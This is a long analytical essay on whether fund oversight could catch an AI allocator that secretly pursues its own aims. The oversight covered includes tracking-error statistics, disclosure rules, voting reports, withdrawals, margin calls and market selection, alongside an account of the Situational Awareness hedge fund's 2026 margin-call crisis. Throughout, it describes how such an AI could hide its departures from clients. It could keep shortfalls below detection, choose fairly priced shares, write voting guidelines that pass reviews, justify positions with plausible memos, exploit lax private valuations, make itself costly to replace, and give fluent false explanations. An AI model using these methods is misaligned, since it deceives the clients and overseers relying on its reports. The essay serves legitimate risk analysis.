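Statisticians often treat a t of 2 as a sign that luck is an unlikely explanation, because chance alone produces a value at least that far from zero only about one time in twenty. With a shortfall of 0.2 per cent and a tracking error of 2 per cent, t equals 0.1 times the square root of the number of years, so it takes 400 years to reach 2. Checking the returns daily doesn't shorten the wait, because t depends on the length of the record, not how often anyone measures it.

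| Yearly cost of the hidden aim | Tracking error of 2% | Tracking error of 1% | Tracking error of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 400 years | 100 years | 25 years |
| 0.5% | 64 years | 16 years | 4 years |
| 1% | 16 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 2% | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |

A tight limit on tracking error therefore protects clients by shrinking the positions an AI can take and making any loss easier to see. The Canadian plan expects the manager of its passive bond portfolio to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the benchmark over a year, so a shortfall of 0.2 points would be immediately obvious.

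The plan gives its active managers four years to meet their targets. It thoroughly reviews any manager that misses, and may start looking at other managers if the target is still not met after another eight quarters. With a tracking error of 2 per cent, a manager whose expected performance exactly matches the target still misses it half the time by chance. A hidden cost of 0.2 per cent a year raises the chance of a miss only from 50 to 58 per cent, so most reviews would involve managers with no hidden cost.

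Norway's fund illustrates how ordinary such shortfalls are. In 2025 it returned 0.28 percentage points less than its benchmark, according to European Pensions' *NBIM posts 15.1 per cent return in 2025*, but its chief executive described the results as "very strong". Over its whole life it has beaten the benchmark by 0.24 points a year, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 25 close out report*. If its tracking error had averaged half the permitted 1.25 per cent, the t-statistic for that outperformance would only just have reached 2 after 28 years.

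At first, the AI's purchases might improve the fund's returns. If buying 10 per cent of the company pushed its share price up steadily by 20 per cent, the fund would pay about 10 per cent above the old price on average and have a paper gain of 9 per cent, which would disappear when it tried to sell. Until then, a position worth 5 per cent of the fund would add about 0.45 per cent to its return, enough to hide a cost of 0.2 per cent a year for two years.

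A skilled AI could hide a departure from its instructions even more easily. If it could beat the benchmark by one percentage point a year, it could give up 0.2 points of return to pursue its own aim and still beat the benchmark by 0.8. Clients compare their allocator with the benchmark and with other managers, but they don't know what it could have earned.

### Why small departures cost so little

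Losing 3 percentage points a year on the favoured company is a rather bad case for the AI. It would lose far less if it chose a company whose shares were fairly priced.

Consider the best portfolio for a client who likes high returns and dislikes risk. Moving £1 from one share to another can't improve it, and for small amounts it hardly makes it worse, because the client was almost indifferent about where the last pound went. Each further pound moved does a little more harm than the one before, as the portfolio becomes less balanced. The total loss therefore grows with the square of the departure:

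loss ≈ ½ × γ × (tracking error)²

Here, tracking error measures how far returns deviate from those of the client's best portfolio, and γ measures the client's dislike of risk. A client who is content to hold the whole market, with a risk premium of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, has a γ of 0.06/0.2², or 1.5. A tracking error of 2 per cent then costs the client the equivalent of 0.03 per cent a year, or $30 million on a $100 billion fund. Doubling the tracking error would quadruple the cost.

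For fairly priced shares with the same exposure to the market, this loss is entirely extra risk. The average return doesn't fall, so comparing average returns wouldn't reveal the loss, however many years the comparison covered. An AI with some choice over which companies to favour could look for those where pursuing its aim would hurt its clients least.

The square law also limits the AI, because a departure ten times as large costs a hundred times as much. An AI that tried to concentrate a portfolio heavily in a few companies would soon impose risks that clients could see.

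### What clients can see besides returns

Clients also receive lists of holdings and records of votes, and they would easily notice a position large enough to move a company. In the example above, a $50 billion company makes up 0.1 per cent of the benchmark. A $5 billion holding would be 5 per cent of the fund, fifty times the company's benchmark weight, and probably one of the fund's largest positions. Anyone who read the annual review would ask about it. In the United States, the fund would also have to disclose publicly that it owned more than 5 per cent of the company.

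This is a good reply to the 400-year calculation, which assumes that the client knows only the returns. Real clients know a lot more. An AI could avoid notice by keeping its positions small, but owning half a per cent of a company gives it almost no influence through the share price or the vote.

The reply works less well for voting, because an index fund can vote however it likes without changing its holdings or adding tracking error. The Canadian plan delegates voting to its managers, who may delegate it to a third party. It asks the managers to report once a year on whether they voted all the shares and followed their own guidelines. An AI that wrote those guidelines could vote as it wished and still meet both requirements.

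### A reason for every position

A client that notices a large position still has to judge whether it is a problem, because active managers routinely take large positions and are paid to do so. In 2022 an official expert group in Norway called for an investigation into why the country's oil fund used so little of its tracking-error limit, according to the trade magazine IPE. A client like this might welcome a large position if it came with a good argument.

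An AI could write a financial case for investing in almost any large company by pointing to something like a low share price, a new product or a competitor in trouble. It could also concentrate on companies for which that case was already respectable, or argue for looser limits. The Canadian policy requires managers to tell the plan when they think a limit no longer suits economic conditions, and the plan's board may let a manager depart from the limits temporarily.

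Existing oversight of AI in investing offers little reassurance. For a report in 2024, staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee questioned six hedge funds, including Citadel, Renaissance Technologies and Bridgewater. All six said that people reviewed their AI systems and trading decisions, but none named a specific point at which a person had to step in. The funds told investors little about how they tested their systems, and the staff found that the systems' decisions were difficult and sometimes impossible to explain. The report has no evidence of deceit. A system that gave fluent but false explanations would pose a different problem, because clients would not know that they lacked a real one.

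Clients could do better by looking at all the positions together. Suppose an AI makes 40 large purchases, each with a sensible memo, and 35 of them are in companies planning to buy a lot of computing equipment. If half of all suitable companies had such plans, chance would produce a pattern this strong less than one time in a million. That is far better evidence than any plausible record of returns. But an honest manager who thought technology shares were cheap would produce the same pattern, and the client would have to think of checking for computing equipment.

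### Private investments

Benchmarks restrain an allocator least in start-up funding, buyouts and private loans, which give investors far more control over firms than trading in listed shares does. These assets have no daily price and no index that a fund could copy, so tracking error means little for them.

The Canadian plan judges its infrastructure managers against inflation plus 5 percentage points, and its private equity managers against an index of listed shares plus 3 percentage points. It requires an independent appraisal of property at least once a year. If it cannot find an outside valuation of an unlisted investment, it may record the investment at the price it paid. An AI that lent to a company on generous terms might therefore show no loss for years.

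Asset owners can make up for this by approving large deals themselves. The Norwegian fund's executive board must approve any investment above $500 million in a company that is preparing to list its shares, and any above $2.5 billion in unlisted property or renewable energy. Deals of this size are rare enough that the board can examine each one properly. Smaller deals don't need its approval, though a $400 million investment is more than enough to give an investor influence over a start-up.

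### When the AI's aim is also profitable

In the cases so far, the AI's aim has lowered its clients' returns or increased their risk, but some aims might raise returns. An AI that wanted more computing capacity in the world would buy shares in chipmakers and data-centre companies, and lend to them when it could. Technology shares were among the Norwegian fund's best investments in 2025, so an allocator that had bought extra ones for reasons of its own would probably have beaten its benchmark. Its clients would have had no complaint, and they could not have learned that anything was wrong by comparing returns.

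Profitable projects seldom need the AI's money. Oracle's bond sale attracted far more orders than the company could fill, so one more buyer would have changed very little. An AI gains influence only by funding something that other investors wouldn't, such as a data centre slightly too risky for them or a company with a slightly worse plan. Its clients would then start to lose money, but not much at first, and profits from the rest of the portfolio could cover the loss.

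The limits on position size still work in this case, because they don't depend on returns. If a successful chipmaker grows to 12 per cent of the benchmark, an active UCITS fund must hold less of it than the benchmark does, because the fund's cap on a single company is 10 per cent. The German share-ownership group Deutsches Aktieninstitut objects to this effect, arguing in *More consistency in investment limits for funds* (2024) that the cap is especially hard on fast-growing companies.

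The European Commission has proposed to relax the limit on how much of a fund's assets can be invested in one issuer. Funds managed by reference to a recognised index would get the 20 per cent limit that now applies only to index trackers, though probably not before the third quarter of 2028, according to Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission proposes further changes to UCITS Directive* (2026). American law is already more lenient when a holding rises in value. A diversified fund that bought shares worth 4 per cent of its assets may keep them all if they grow to 12 per cent, because the 5 per cent rule applies only when the fund buys.

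## Client withdrawals and lenders' margin calls

An allocator that keeps to its mandate can still lose control of the money it manages. Clients can withdraw their money after a bad year, and lenders can demand repayment within a day. Both react to losses whatever the cause, so they could stop a misaligned AI without suspecting that it is misaligned.

### How strongly clients follow returns

In *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, Sirri and Tufano (1998) found that ordinary savers in American share funds from 1971 to 1990 invested heavily in the best performers but were much slower to leave the worst. A misaligned AI that ran such a fund badly might therefore keep many of its clients for years.

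*The Determinants of the Flow of Funds of Managed Portfolios* (Del Guercio and Tkac, 2002) found that pension funds are readier than savers to withdraw money from poor performers and less prone to rush into recent winners. But they aren't very good at telling a bad manager from an unlucky one. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) followed about 3,400 American pension plans and similar investors from 1994 to 2003. These investors hired managers after high returns, which then didn't last. When they replaced a manager, they would have done about as well by keeping the old one.

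Clients withdraw their money fastest from funds whose assets are hard to sell. In *Investor Flows and Fragility in Corporate Bond Funds* (2017), Goldstein, Jiang and Ng found that investors in corporate bond funds respond more to bad returns than to good ones. Clients who leave early get a better price, because the fund then has to sell bonds cheaply and the clients who stay bear much of the cost.

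### Being right and still having to sell

Withdrawals do the most harm to a manager who disagrees with the market. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows why with a simple model, in which clients judge a manager only by its latest return. Take a company that is really worth £100 million:

1. Other traders are too gloomy about the company and will put only £70 million into its shares. The manager invests all £20 million of its clients' money, so the company trades at £90 million.
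2. The other traders become gloomier and will put in only £60 million. The share price falls by 20 per cent, which cuts the manager's holding to £16 million.
3. The clients see the loss and withdraw £4 million, so the manager has to sell shares to pay them. It now has £12 million in the company, which trades at £72 million.
4. The gloom lifts, and the company trades at £100 million.

The fall in step 2 already includes the effect of the forced sale in step 3. The model works out both together, using this rule for the clients:

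money left = starting money × (1 − a × loss)

If clients never withdraw, a is 1 and the manager's funds fall only by its investment losses. In the example a is 2, so a 20 per cent loss shrinks the funds by 40 per cent once clients have withdrawn. If the clients had stayed, the price would have fallen only to about £77 million and their £20 million would have grown to £22.2 million. Instead they end up with £20.7 million, including what they took out. The manager had the least money to invest when the shares were the best bargain, at £72 million.

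A misaligned AI that bought shares to make a company's capital cheaper would be worse off than this manager, because the price might never recover. Its clients would also have to be very patient, because companies take many years to adjust their discount rates to a change in their cost of capital. The Canadian pension plan, by comparison, gives its active managers four years to meet their targets.

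Real clients know more than those in the model. Some would add money after a fall if they understood the investment and still believed in it, and an AI that wrote persuasive letters might keep more clients from withdrawing.

### How a margin call works

Lenders have less reason to be patient. An allocator that has $1 of clients' money and borrows $3 can buy $4 of shares. If the shares fall by 25 per cent, they are worth $3, all of which the allocator owes to the lender, and the clients have nothing left. More generally, if the allocator holds L dollars of shares for each dollar of clients' money, a fall of 1/L wipes out the clients' money.

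The lender acts long before that. Hedge funds mostly borrow from prime brokers, banks that hold the funds' shares as security. The broker might require the clients' money to make up at least 20 per cent of the portfolio's value. After a 10 per cent fall, the allocator has $3.60 of shares and still owes $3. The clients' remaining $0.60 is 17 per cent of the portfolio, so the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or security.

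If the allocator has no spare cash, it has to sell $0.60 of shares to repay part of the loan. If this pushes the price down another 5 per cent, it has to sell $0.60 more. By then the share price has fallen 14.5 per cent, but the clients have lost 55 per cent of their money and the allocator has sold about a third of its shares.

A bank can sometimes end its trades with a fund even if the fund has posted enough collateral. Contracts for swaps and other derivatives may allow this when the fund's value drops by a certain amount over a set period, according to *Lifetime achievement award*, Risk.net's profile of Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel. An AI could borrow to hold four times as many shares, but it might lose them within days.

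### The near-collapse of Situational Awareness

In July 2026 margin calls nearly destroyed Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to buy shares in companies supplying the AI industry. People ran the fund and used AI tools for research. Duprey (2026) reports in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* that the fund was paying Anthropic $18 million a year. The episode is evidence of lenders' power over whoever controls investment capital, but it has no bearing on whether AI systems are misaligned.

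Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the fund in 2024 after publishing a long essay that predicted a huge expansion of AI infrastructure. Duprey puts its starting capital at about $225 million. By 2025 Aschenbrenner controlled more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The fund gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Li's article *AI“神童”折戟华尔街* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

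Reports differ on how large the fund became. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) put it at "well over $20 billion". *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) gave $24 billion, and *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) gave $45 billion. The estimates may refer to different dates. The fund fell by 67 per cent in July, and *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) reported a loss of roughly $30 billion that month, which fits best with the highest estimate.

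The amount the fund borrowed is also uncertain. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, while Duprey puts the borrowing at up to four times the fund's equity. These ratios probably apply to only part of the portfolio. According to Faber, four shares that were among the fund's largest holdings earlier in the year each fell by more than 35 per cent in July. A fund that had borrowed three times its capital to buy such shares would have lost all of that capital.

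According to Duprey, the fund also had three-quarters of its share portfolio in three companies: CoreWeave, the memory-chip maker SanDisk and the data-centre company IREN. It had bet against software companies too, but Faber reports that some of their shares rose sharply.

When AI shares fell in July, rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell, according to Roytburg. The banks asked for more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. In a letter to clients reported by Reuters, Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run (Sen and Saini, 2026).

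On 29 July the fund tried to sell part of its stake in Anthropic. It could approach only firms that already held Anthropic shares, because Anthropic had to approve any transfer. Dina reports that the fund offered a 20 per cent discount and gave buyers twelve hours to decide. Before the stock market opened on 30 July, Citadel agreed to buy most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10 per cent below their market value, according to Roytburg. Li puts the value of the shares sold at about $16 billion, so the discount alone would have cost the fund's clients around $1.6 billion.

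In August the SEC subpoenaed several large banks for information about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry can end without any action, as Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) note in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*. The fund said it would cooperate.

Aschenbrenner may have been right about the companies. Duprey reports that revenue rose by 571 per cent at Nebius, which rents out computing power, and profit rose by 632 per cent at the chipmaker SK Hynix, yet their shares fell by between 27 and 51 per cent in a month. Zuckerman and colleagues reported that shares in the fund's portfolio rose on the day the sale became public. But AI shares fell again in October, so it isn't clear that they were cheap in July.

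This is close to Shleifer and Vishny's story, except that the pressure came from lenders. Many of the fund's clients had agreed to lock up their money for years and couldn't have left quickly, according to *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*, a finance newsletter. Bao writes in *“AI股神爆仓”前*, another Wallstreetcn article, that some clients had warned Aschenbrenner about the borrowing before the crisis.

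### What the fund kept

Citadel bought only the listed shares that the fund had financed with borrowed money, according to Zuckerman and colleagues. The fund kept the rest. Roytburg reports that a deal to sell the fund's Anthropic stake fell through, although Dina's headline describes the stake as sold. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* still listed the stake in November, at about $5 billion. Roytburg valued the whole fund at $10 billion after the sale to Citadel, and Hedgeweek valued it at more than $10 billion in November.

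If its shares fall by 35 per cent, an investor without debts loses 35 per cent and can wait for prices to recover, because no bank can make it sell. But an investor that owes too much on some assets may have to sell others that it bought without borrowing. The fund nearly had to give up its Anthropic stake to repay what it had borrowed for other shares.

The stake also gave the fund very little influence. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking before listing, $5 billion would buy less than 0.4 per cent of the company, and its founders control a majority of the ordinary votes.

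The fund's investors had some reason to forgive it, because it was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*). Later investors did less well. The trading firm Jane Street told its own investors that its stake was flat for the year, though still worth more than it had paid (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). JPMorgan stopped lending to the fund, and Aschenbrenner promised to stop borrowing from banks. Hedgeweek reported that by November he was discussing new loans.

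### How quickly money can leave

The terms on which an allocator holds its capital determine how long it can survive poor returns. Typical terms are:

| Type of capital | When clients can take it out | What else can end the allocator's control |
|---|---|---|
| Daily-dealing fund | Any working day | The fund's board or administrator can replace the manager |
| Hedge fund | Often every three months, with one to three months' notice | Margin calls |
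| Private fund | After about ten years | A vote by a large majority of clients |
| Listed vehicle | Never, though they can sell their shares to others | A shareholder vote |
| Allocator's own wealth | There are no clients | Margin calls, if it borrows |

Letting clients withdraw money on any business day is dangerous for a fund whose assets are hard to sell. The main fund run by Neil Woodford, a well-known British investor, shrank from about £10 billion in 2017 to under £4 billion two years later after poor returns and heavy withdrawals. In June 2019 Kent County Council asked for about £250 million of its pension money back, and the fund suspended withdrawals. Its administrator dismissed Woodford that October.

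Hedge funds can delay withdrawals, but they may still lose the capital later. After heavy losses in 2008, Citadel temporarily stopped clients from withdrawing their money. Its main funds gained more than 60 per cent the next year, but its assets still fell to $11 billion, partly because clients left once they could, according to Quartr's *Citadel*.

The funds with the most control over companies are the hardest for clients to leave. These are private funds, which invest in start-ups, buyouts and private loans, and their clients usually commit money for about ten years. A client who wants to leave early has to find someone to buy its stake, often at a discount. *Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) found that managers with better returns were more likely to raise another fund, and raised larger ones. A misaligned AI with poor returns might therefore be unable to raise a second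 fund, but it could spend years steering the companies in its first.

A listed vehicle, such as a British investment trust, raises money once by selling shares and never has to buy them back. If investors dislike its manager, the trust's share price may fall to £85 for every £100 of assets. An activist investor can then buy the shares cheaply and try to replace the manager or have the assets paid out to shareholders. In November 2026 the hedge fund Saba Capital was set to take over the trust Edinburgh Worldwide from the fund manager Baillie Gifford, Hedgeweek reported.

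An allocator that invests only its own wealth has no clients who could withdraw money, but it can still lose everything if it borrows to invest. Archegos mainly managed the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, and collapsed in 2021 when it couldn't meet margin calls on a few very large bets. Semafor compared Archegos with Situational Awareness. For an AI to have its own wealth, a company or a person would have to hold it on the AI's behalf.

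### Whether good returns would free an AI

Good returns would largely protect an AI from withdrawals. Clients rarely leave a fund that is making them good money, and new ones may accept long lock-ups to get in. But the AI would first need a track record. Bao reports that pension funds and other institutions mostly avoided Situational Awareness because Aschenbrenner had never managed money professionally.

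Berk and Green's *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) gives a reason to doubt that a growing fund could keep beating the market. In its model, clients send money to a skilled manager until the fund is too large for the manager to find enough good investments. The manager then has a lot of capital but earns ordinary returns, and a run of poor returns can lead clients to withdraw their money. An AI could avoid the fall in returns by refusing new money, but it would then control less capital.

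Some successful fund managers stop needing clients. The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies closed its Medallion fund to outsiders long ago and now runs it mainly for its own staff. If an AI earned profits as large as Medallion's, the money would belong to the people or company operating the AI. These operators could switch it off or replace it, but they would have little reason to while it was making them money.

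Lenders care much less about past success. Situational Awareness had gained 439 per cent in six months, but its banks still made margin calls when the shares it held fell. An AI could protect itself from margin calls by not borrowing, but then $10 billion of capital would buy only $10 billion of shares, when borrowing might have let it hold $40 billion. If it also had a good record and clients who had committed their money for ten years, it would be unlikely to lose the capital through poor returns alone before it had time to influence companies.

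## Rival investors: who fills the gap and who gains assets over time

Rival investors can limit an allocator even when its own clients and lenders do nothing to restrain it. They can fund a company that the allocator refuses to fund, which may take only weeks. If they also earn higher returns than the allocator, their share of all capital grows relative to its share, though it can take decades for them to outgrow it.

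### Refusing a project and subsidising one

Suppose a data centre costs £100 million to build and its future profits are worth £110 million today. If a misaligned AI refuses to fund it, another investor can take the £10 million gain. If the profits are worth only £80 million, no ordinary investor will build it, but the AI can if it accepts a £20 million loss. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise argue that turning down a profitable project changes little, because other investors will pay for it, whereas an unprofitable project goes ahead only if someone is willing to lose money on it.

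An AI would find it hard to cut off a healthy company's funding unless most other funders also refused, as many of the coal industry's banks did. Selling shares in protest may even backfire because, as Berk and van Binsbergen point out, the buyers probably care less about the seller's cause and so put less pressure on the company.

Subsidising a company is easier, but the AI's clients pay for it. A $100 billion fund that gives up 0.2 per cent a year can lose $200 million a year. That would cover the losses on $1 billion of projects if they are worth 80 cents for each dollar spent, $4 billion if they are worth 95 cents, or $20 billion if they are worth 99 cents. But investors disagree about what projects are worth, and a project that one investor expects to lose 1 per cent will look profitable to another. The cheapest projects to subsidise are therefore the most likely to go ahead without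 a subsidy.

The AI doesn't have to provide all the money. Ordinary investors could put £80 million into the £100 million data centre in return for all its profits, and the AI could add the other £20 million and get nothing back. The AI would lose as much as if it had funded the whole project, while tying up only a fifth of the capital, but clients would notice a total loss on £20 million much sooner than a disappointing return on £100 million.

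Investors with non-financial aims can also waste money by competing to own the same companies. Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, model this competition and identify strategies that have more impact and earn higher returns than the most common ones. They find that a company can sometimes do more good by raising its profits than by directly raising its value to society. An AI could similarly help a favoured project become profitable, perhaps with better engineering advice, and let ordinary investors fund it.

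Impact funds, which are venture capital funds with a social aim alongside a financial one, give some idea of what subsidies cost. *Impact Investing*, by Barber, Morse and Yasuda, found that they earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than traditional venture funds. At that gap, £1 would grow over ten years to £2.02 in an impact fund, compared with £3.11 in a traditional fund earning 12 per cent a year. Investors' choices of fund suggest they were willing to give up 2.5 to 3.7 points a year, which is less than they seem to have lost. Some of the gap may reflect less skilled managers. The clients of an AI with a hidden aim would not have agreed to give up anything, and a shortfall of this size would make it hard for the AI to raise a second fund.

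### The theory that markets weed out bad investors

Economists have long argued that competition removes anyone who fails to maximise profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the argument to Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953. Friedman wrote that a business that does not maximise its returns tends to lose resources and can survive only if outsiders add more. Alchian made the weaker claim that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing.

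Later economists worked out when the argument holds for investors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed in one type of model that, among equally patient investors, only those with accurate forecasts keep a share of the wealth in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies. It requires four conditions:

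- Markets are complete, meaning that investors can bet on every event that might affect them.
- All investors are equally patient.
- Total consumption stays within fixed limits, or at least does not grow too quickly.
- At least one investor forecasts correctly.

When investors differ in patience, a single number for each of them determines who survives. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, define it as:

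survival index = ln(patience) − forecast error

Only investors with the highest index can survive. In the worked example, an investor with a patience of 0.96 spends 4 per cent of its wealth each period and invests the rest. The forecast error is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability), weighted by the true probabilities. If an event has a 50 per cent chance and an investor believes the chance is 60 per cent, the error is:

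0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

This costs the investor about 2 per cent of its wealth per period, compared with an accurate rival. But if the mistaken investor spends only 1 per cent of its wealth and the accurate one spends 4 per cent, the mistaken one eventually owns almost everything, because its index is higher (−0.030 against −0.041).

These results are about bad forecasts, whereas a misaligned AI might forecast perfectly and still choose a portfolio that suits its own aim. The two cases can be mathematically the same. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) note in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that an investor with wrong beliefs behaves exactly like one with correct beliefs who values money more in some circumstances than in others. An AI that especially wanted to be rich in futures with many data centres would therefore invest like someone who overestimated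 the chance of those futures.

Patience could help a misaligned AI gain on rival investors. If it controlled wealth of its own, it could spend 1 per cent a year on its aim and still grow faster than equally skilled families and foundations that spent 4 per cent. An AI managing other people's money has less control over how fast its assets grow, because its clients decide how much to take out.

The four conditions are also demanding. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, conclude that markets may fail to favour accurate investors when markets are incomplete, when consumption grows too quickly or when patience and beliefs are correlated. For example, over-optimistic investors can push prices so high that accurate investors prefer to spend now rather than save, and so end up with less. Real markets are incomplete, so the theorems don't guarantee that a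 misaligned AI would lose its capital.

Even where the theorems hold, selection can be slow. Suppose the investor who thinks the chance is 60 per cent and the accurate one start with equal wealth, are equally patient and bet against each other repeatedly. The mistaken investor's share of their combined wealth typically takes about 108 bets to fall from a half to a tenth. That is about five months if they settle a bet every trading day, but more than a century if they settle one a year. An AI that made long-term investments would be closer to the second case.

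### Moving prices with very little wealth

In that example, the price of a bet is the average of the two investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so the mistaken investor affects the price less as it gets poorer. But Kogan and colleagues (2006) show that investors can keep affecting prices after losing nearly all their wealth.

In one of the 2004 draft's illustrations, an accurate investor and a pessimist each start with half the wealth. If the model's periods are years, the economy grows by about 5 per cent a year, while the pessimist expects it to shrink by 4 per cent. After 25 years, in the most likely case, the pessimist has 1 per cent of the wealth. But it has bet most of that on economic collapse, and it still strongly affects the price of claims that pay out only in a collapse. Everyone would badly need money then, so even small purchases of these claims move their price. Share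 prices depend partly on what shares would be worth in a collapse, so the pessimist affects them too. In the draft's simplest example, a trader with a negligible amount of money halves the price of the only share.

This kind of influence would be of little use for steering companies because it affects the market as a whole. For example, an AI that wanted more data centres would gain nothing by making insurance against a crash more expensive.

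A result in the draft that matters more for a misaligned AI is that a moderately over-optimistic investor can end up with almost all the wealth when investors are more cautious than would maximise their long-run growth. This happens because the over-optimistic investor takes profitable risks that accurate investors decline. In a later paper, Kogan and colleagues report that an investor's survival depends on how forecast errors compare with attitudes to risk. An AI that bought risky, fast-growing companies for its own reasons might therefore gain wealth relative to its rivals.

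### Twenty years of compounding

Simple arithmetic shows how slowly an allocator shrinks when it gives up returns. Suppose it starts with a share s of all capital and each year its assets grow by a factor g relative to everyone else's. If nobody adds or withdraws money, its share after t years is:

share = s × gᵗ / (1 − s + s × gᵗ)

If an allocator gives up one percentage point of return a year, g is about 0.99. Starting with 5 per cent of all capital, it would hold 4.1 per cent after 20 years, and its share would take about 72 years to halve. If it can beat other investors by two points a year and gives up one of them to pursue its own aims, g is 1.01 and its share rises to 6 per cent over the same 20 years.

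| Yearly return compared with other investors | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points lower | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| 1 point lower | 4.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.2 points lower | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 1 point higher | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 points higher | 6.0% | 7.3% | 12.4% |

The skilled allocator grows more slowly because it pursues its aim, ending up with 6 per cent instead of 7.3 per cent after 20 years. Its clients still do better than other investors, so they have no obvious reason to complain.

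One percentage point a year is also a lot of money. If all capital were worth $50 trillion, roughly the value of the American stock market in 2021, a 5 per cent share would be $2.5 trillion, and one percentage point of that would give the AI $25 billion a year to spend. That would cover the losses on $250 billion invested in projects worth 90 cents on the dollar. The $250 billion is more than three times what Meta spent on capital projects in 2025. In practice, mandates would keep most of the $2.5 trillion in existing shares, where it would not fund new projects.

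The skill is harder to acquire. Beating other investors by two percentage points on $2.5 trillion means making $50 billion a year more than they would on the same sum. Citadel's $16 billion of profit for its clients in 2022 was a record for a hedge fund firm at the time. Large funds also struggle to maintain high returns. The 100 largest hedge funds returned 6 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 7 per cent for the industry as a whole, according to Hedgeweek's *Largest hedge funds lag behind wider industry in H1 2026*. Half a year is too short to prove much, but the difference is in the direction that Berk and Green's model of growing funds predicts.

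The arithmetic also leaves out clients, who can shift assets between investors much faster than compounding returns can. China's quant funds, which use computer models to choose trades, more than doubled their assets in less than a year, to over 2.6 trillion yuan, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026). Clients could leave an allocator just as quickly if its returns were visibly poor.

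### The employee who takes the strategies

An AI's skill might also be worth more than the capital it starts with. Xu and Shulman's *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (2021) illustrates this with a rogue employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund. The employee has $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money, and would need 13 years to catch up even if that money grew at twice the fund's yearly rate.

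The 13-year figure is right only if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year, since doubling 13 times multiplies it by about 8,000. If the fund earned 5 per cent a year, the employee would have to earn 110 per cent. If twice the growth rate means that the employee earns 10 per cent a year and the fund 5, catching up takes 198 years.

Xu and Shulman use this calculation to argue that comparing bank balances is a mistake. The employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, so they put the employee's real share of the fund's wealth nearer 10 per cent than 0.01 per cent. That is possible. If the strategies beat the market by one point a year, they earn the trillion-dollar fund an extra $10 billion, and at ten times yearly earnings they would be worth $100 billion, or 10 per cent of the fund. But the estimate is generous, because strategies usually earn less once a second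 firm trades on them.

They apply the same reasoning to an AI that cost $1 trillion to train and escapes from its developer. They assume that a monopoly on the AI would be worth one to three times that cost, that a rival's entry would halve the total profits, and that the rival would win 10 to 50 per cent of the market. They conclude that a copy would be worth $50 billion to $1.5 trillion to the rival, but their assumptions give an upper figure of $750 billion. Even that may be too high, since two sellers can undercut each other until little profit is left.

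People who know profitable strategies attract capital quickly. The quant firm Xantium plans to leave its parent, Tudor, in early 2027 with a record $9 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*. An employee with $100 million who raised that much would multiply the money under their control about 90 times before making a trade. However, Xantium's departure is a planned separation, and investors would be much more cautious about an employee accused of theft or an AI that had escaped.

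An AI could also use its skill without leaving. Suppose its employer discovered that the AI was giving up 0.2 percentage points of return a year for its own aims, but that replacing it would lower returns by a full point. The firm would have a financial reason to keep the AI.

### Whether AI-run funds beat the market

The most striking results come from China. ChinaTechNews reports that quant funds there beat human managers by more than 20 percentage points in 2025, and attributes their success to AI. One large firm, Lingjun, averaged returns of more than 70 per cent. But these figures cover only one year, and the comparison is with human managers, not the market. They also don't show how many of the decisions AI made. Knab (2026), in *Opalesque Roundup*, reports that Asian and Chinese quant strategies "buckled" in July 2026.

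American and European evidence is just as mixed. Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September* reports that rule-based funds had an excellent September 2026, while hedge funds overall were flat. But many rule-based funds follow fairly simple price trends, so their success doesn't necessarily show that AI is good at investing. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that the AI hedge fund Numerai grew from about $540 million to more than $900 million in a year. This growth shows that clients want such funds, but not how well the funds perform. Numerai also plans a soft close, which normally means turning away new clients. Funds often do this when they doubt they could invest more money equally well.

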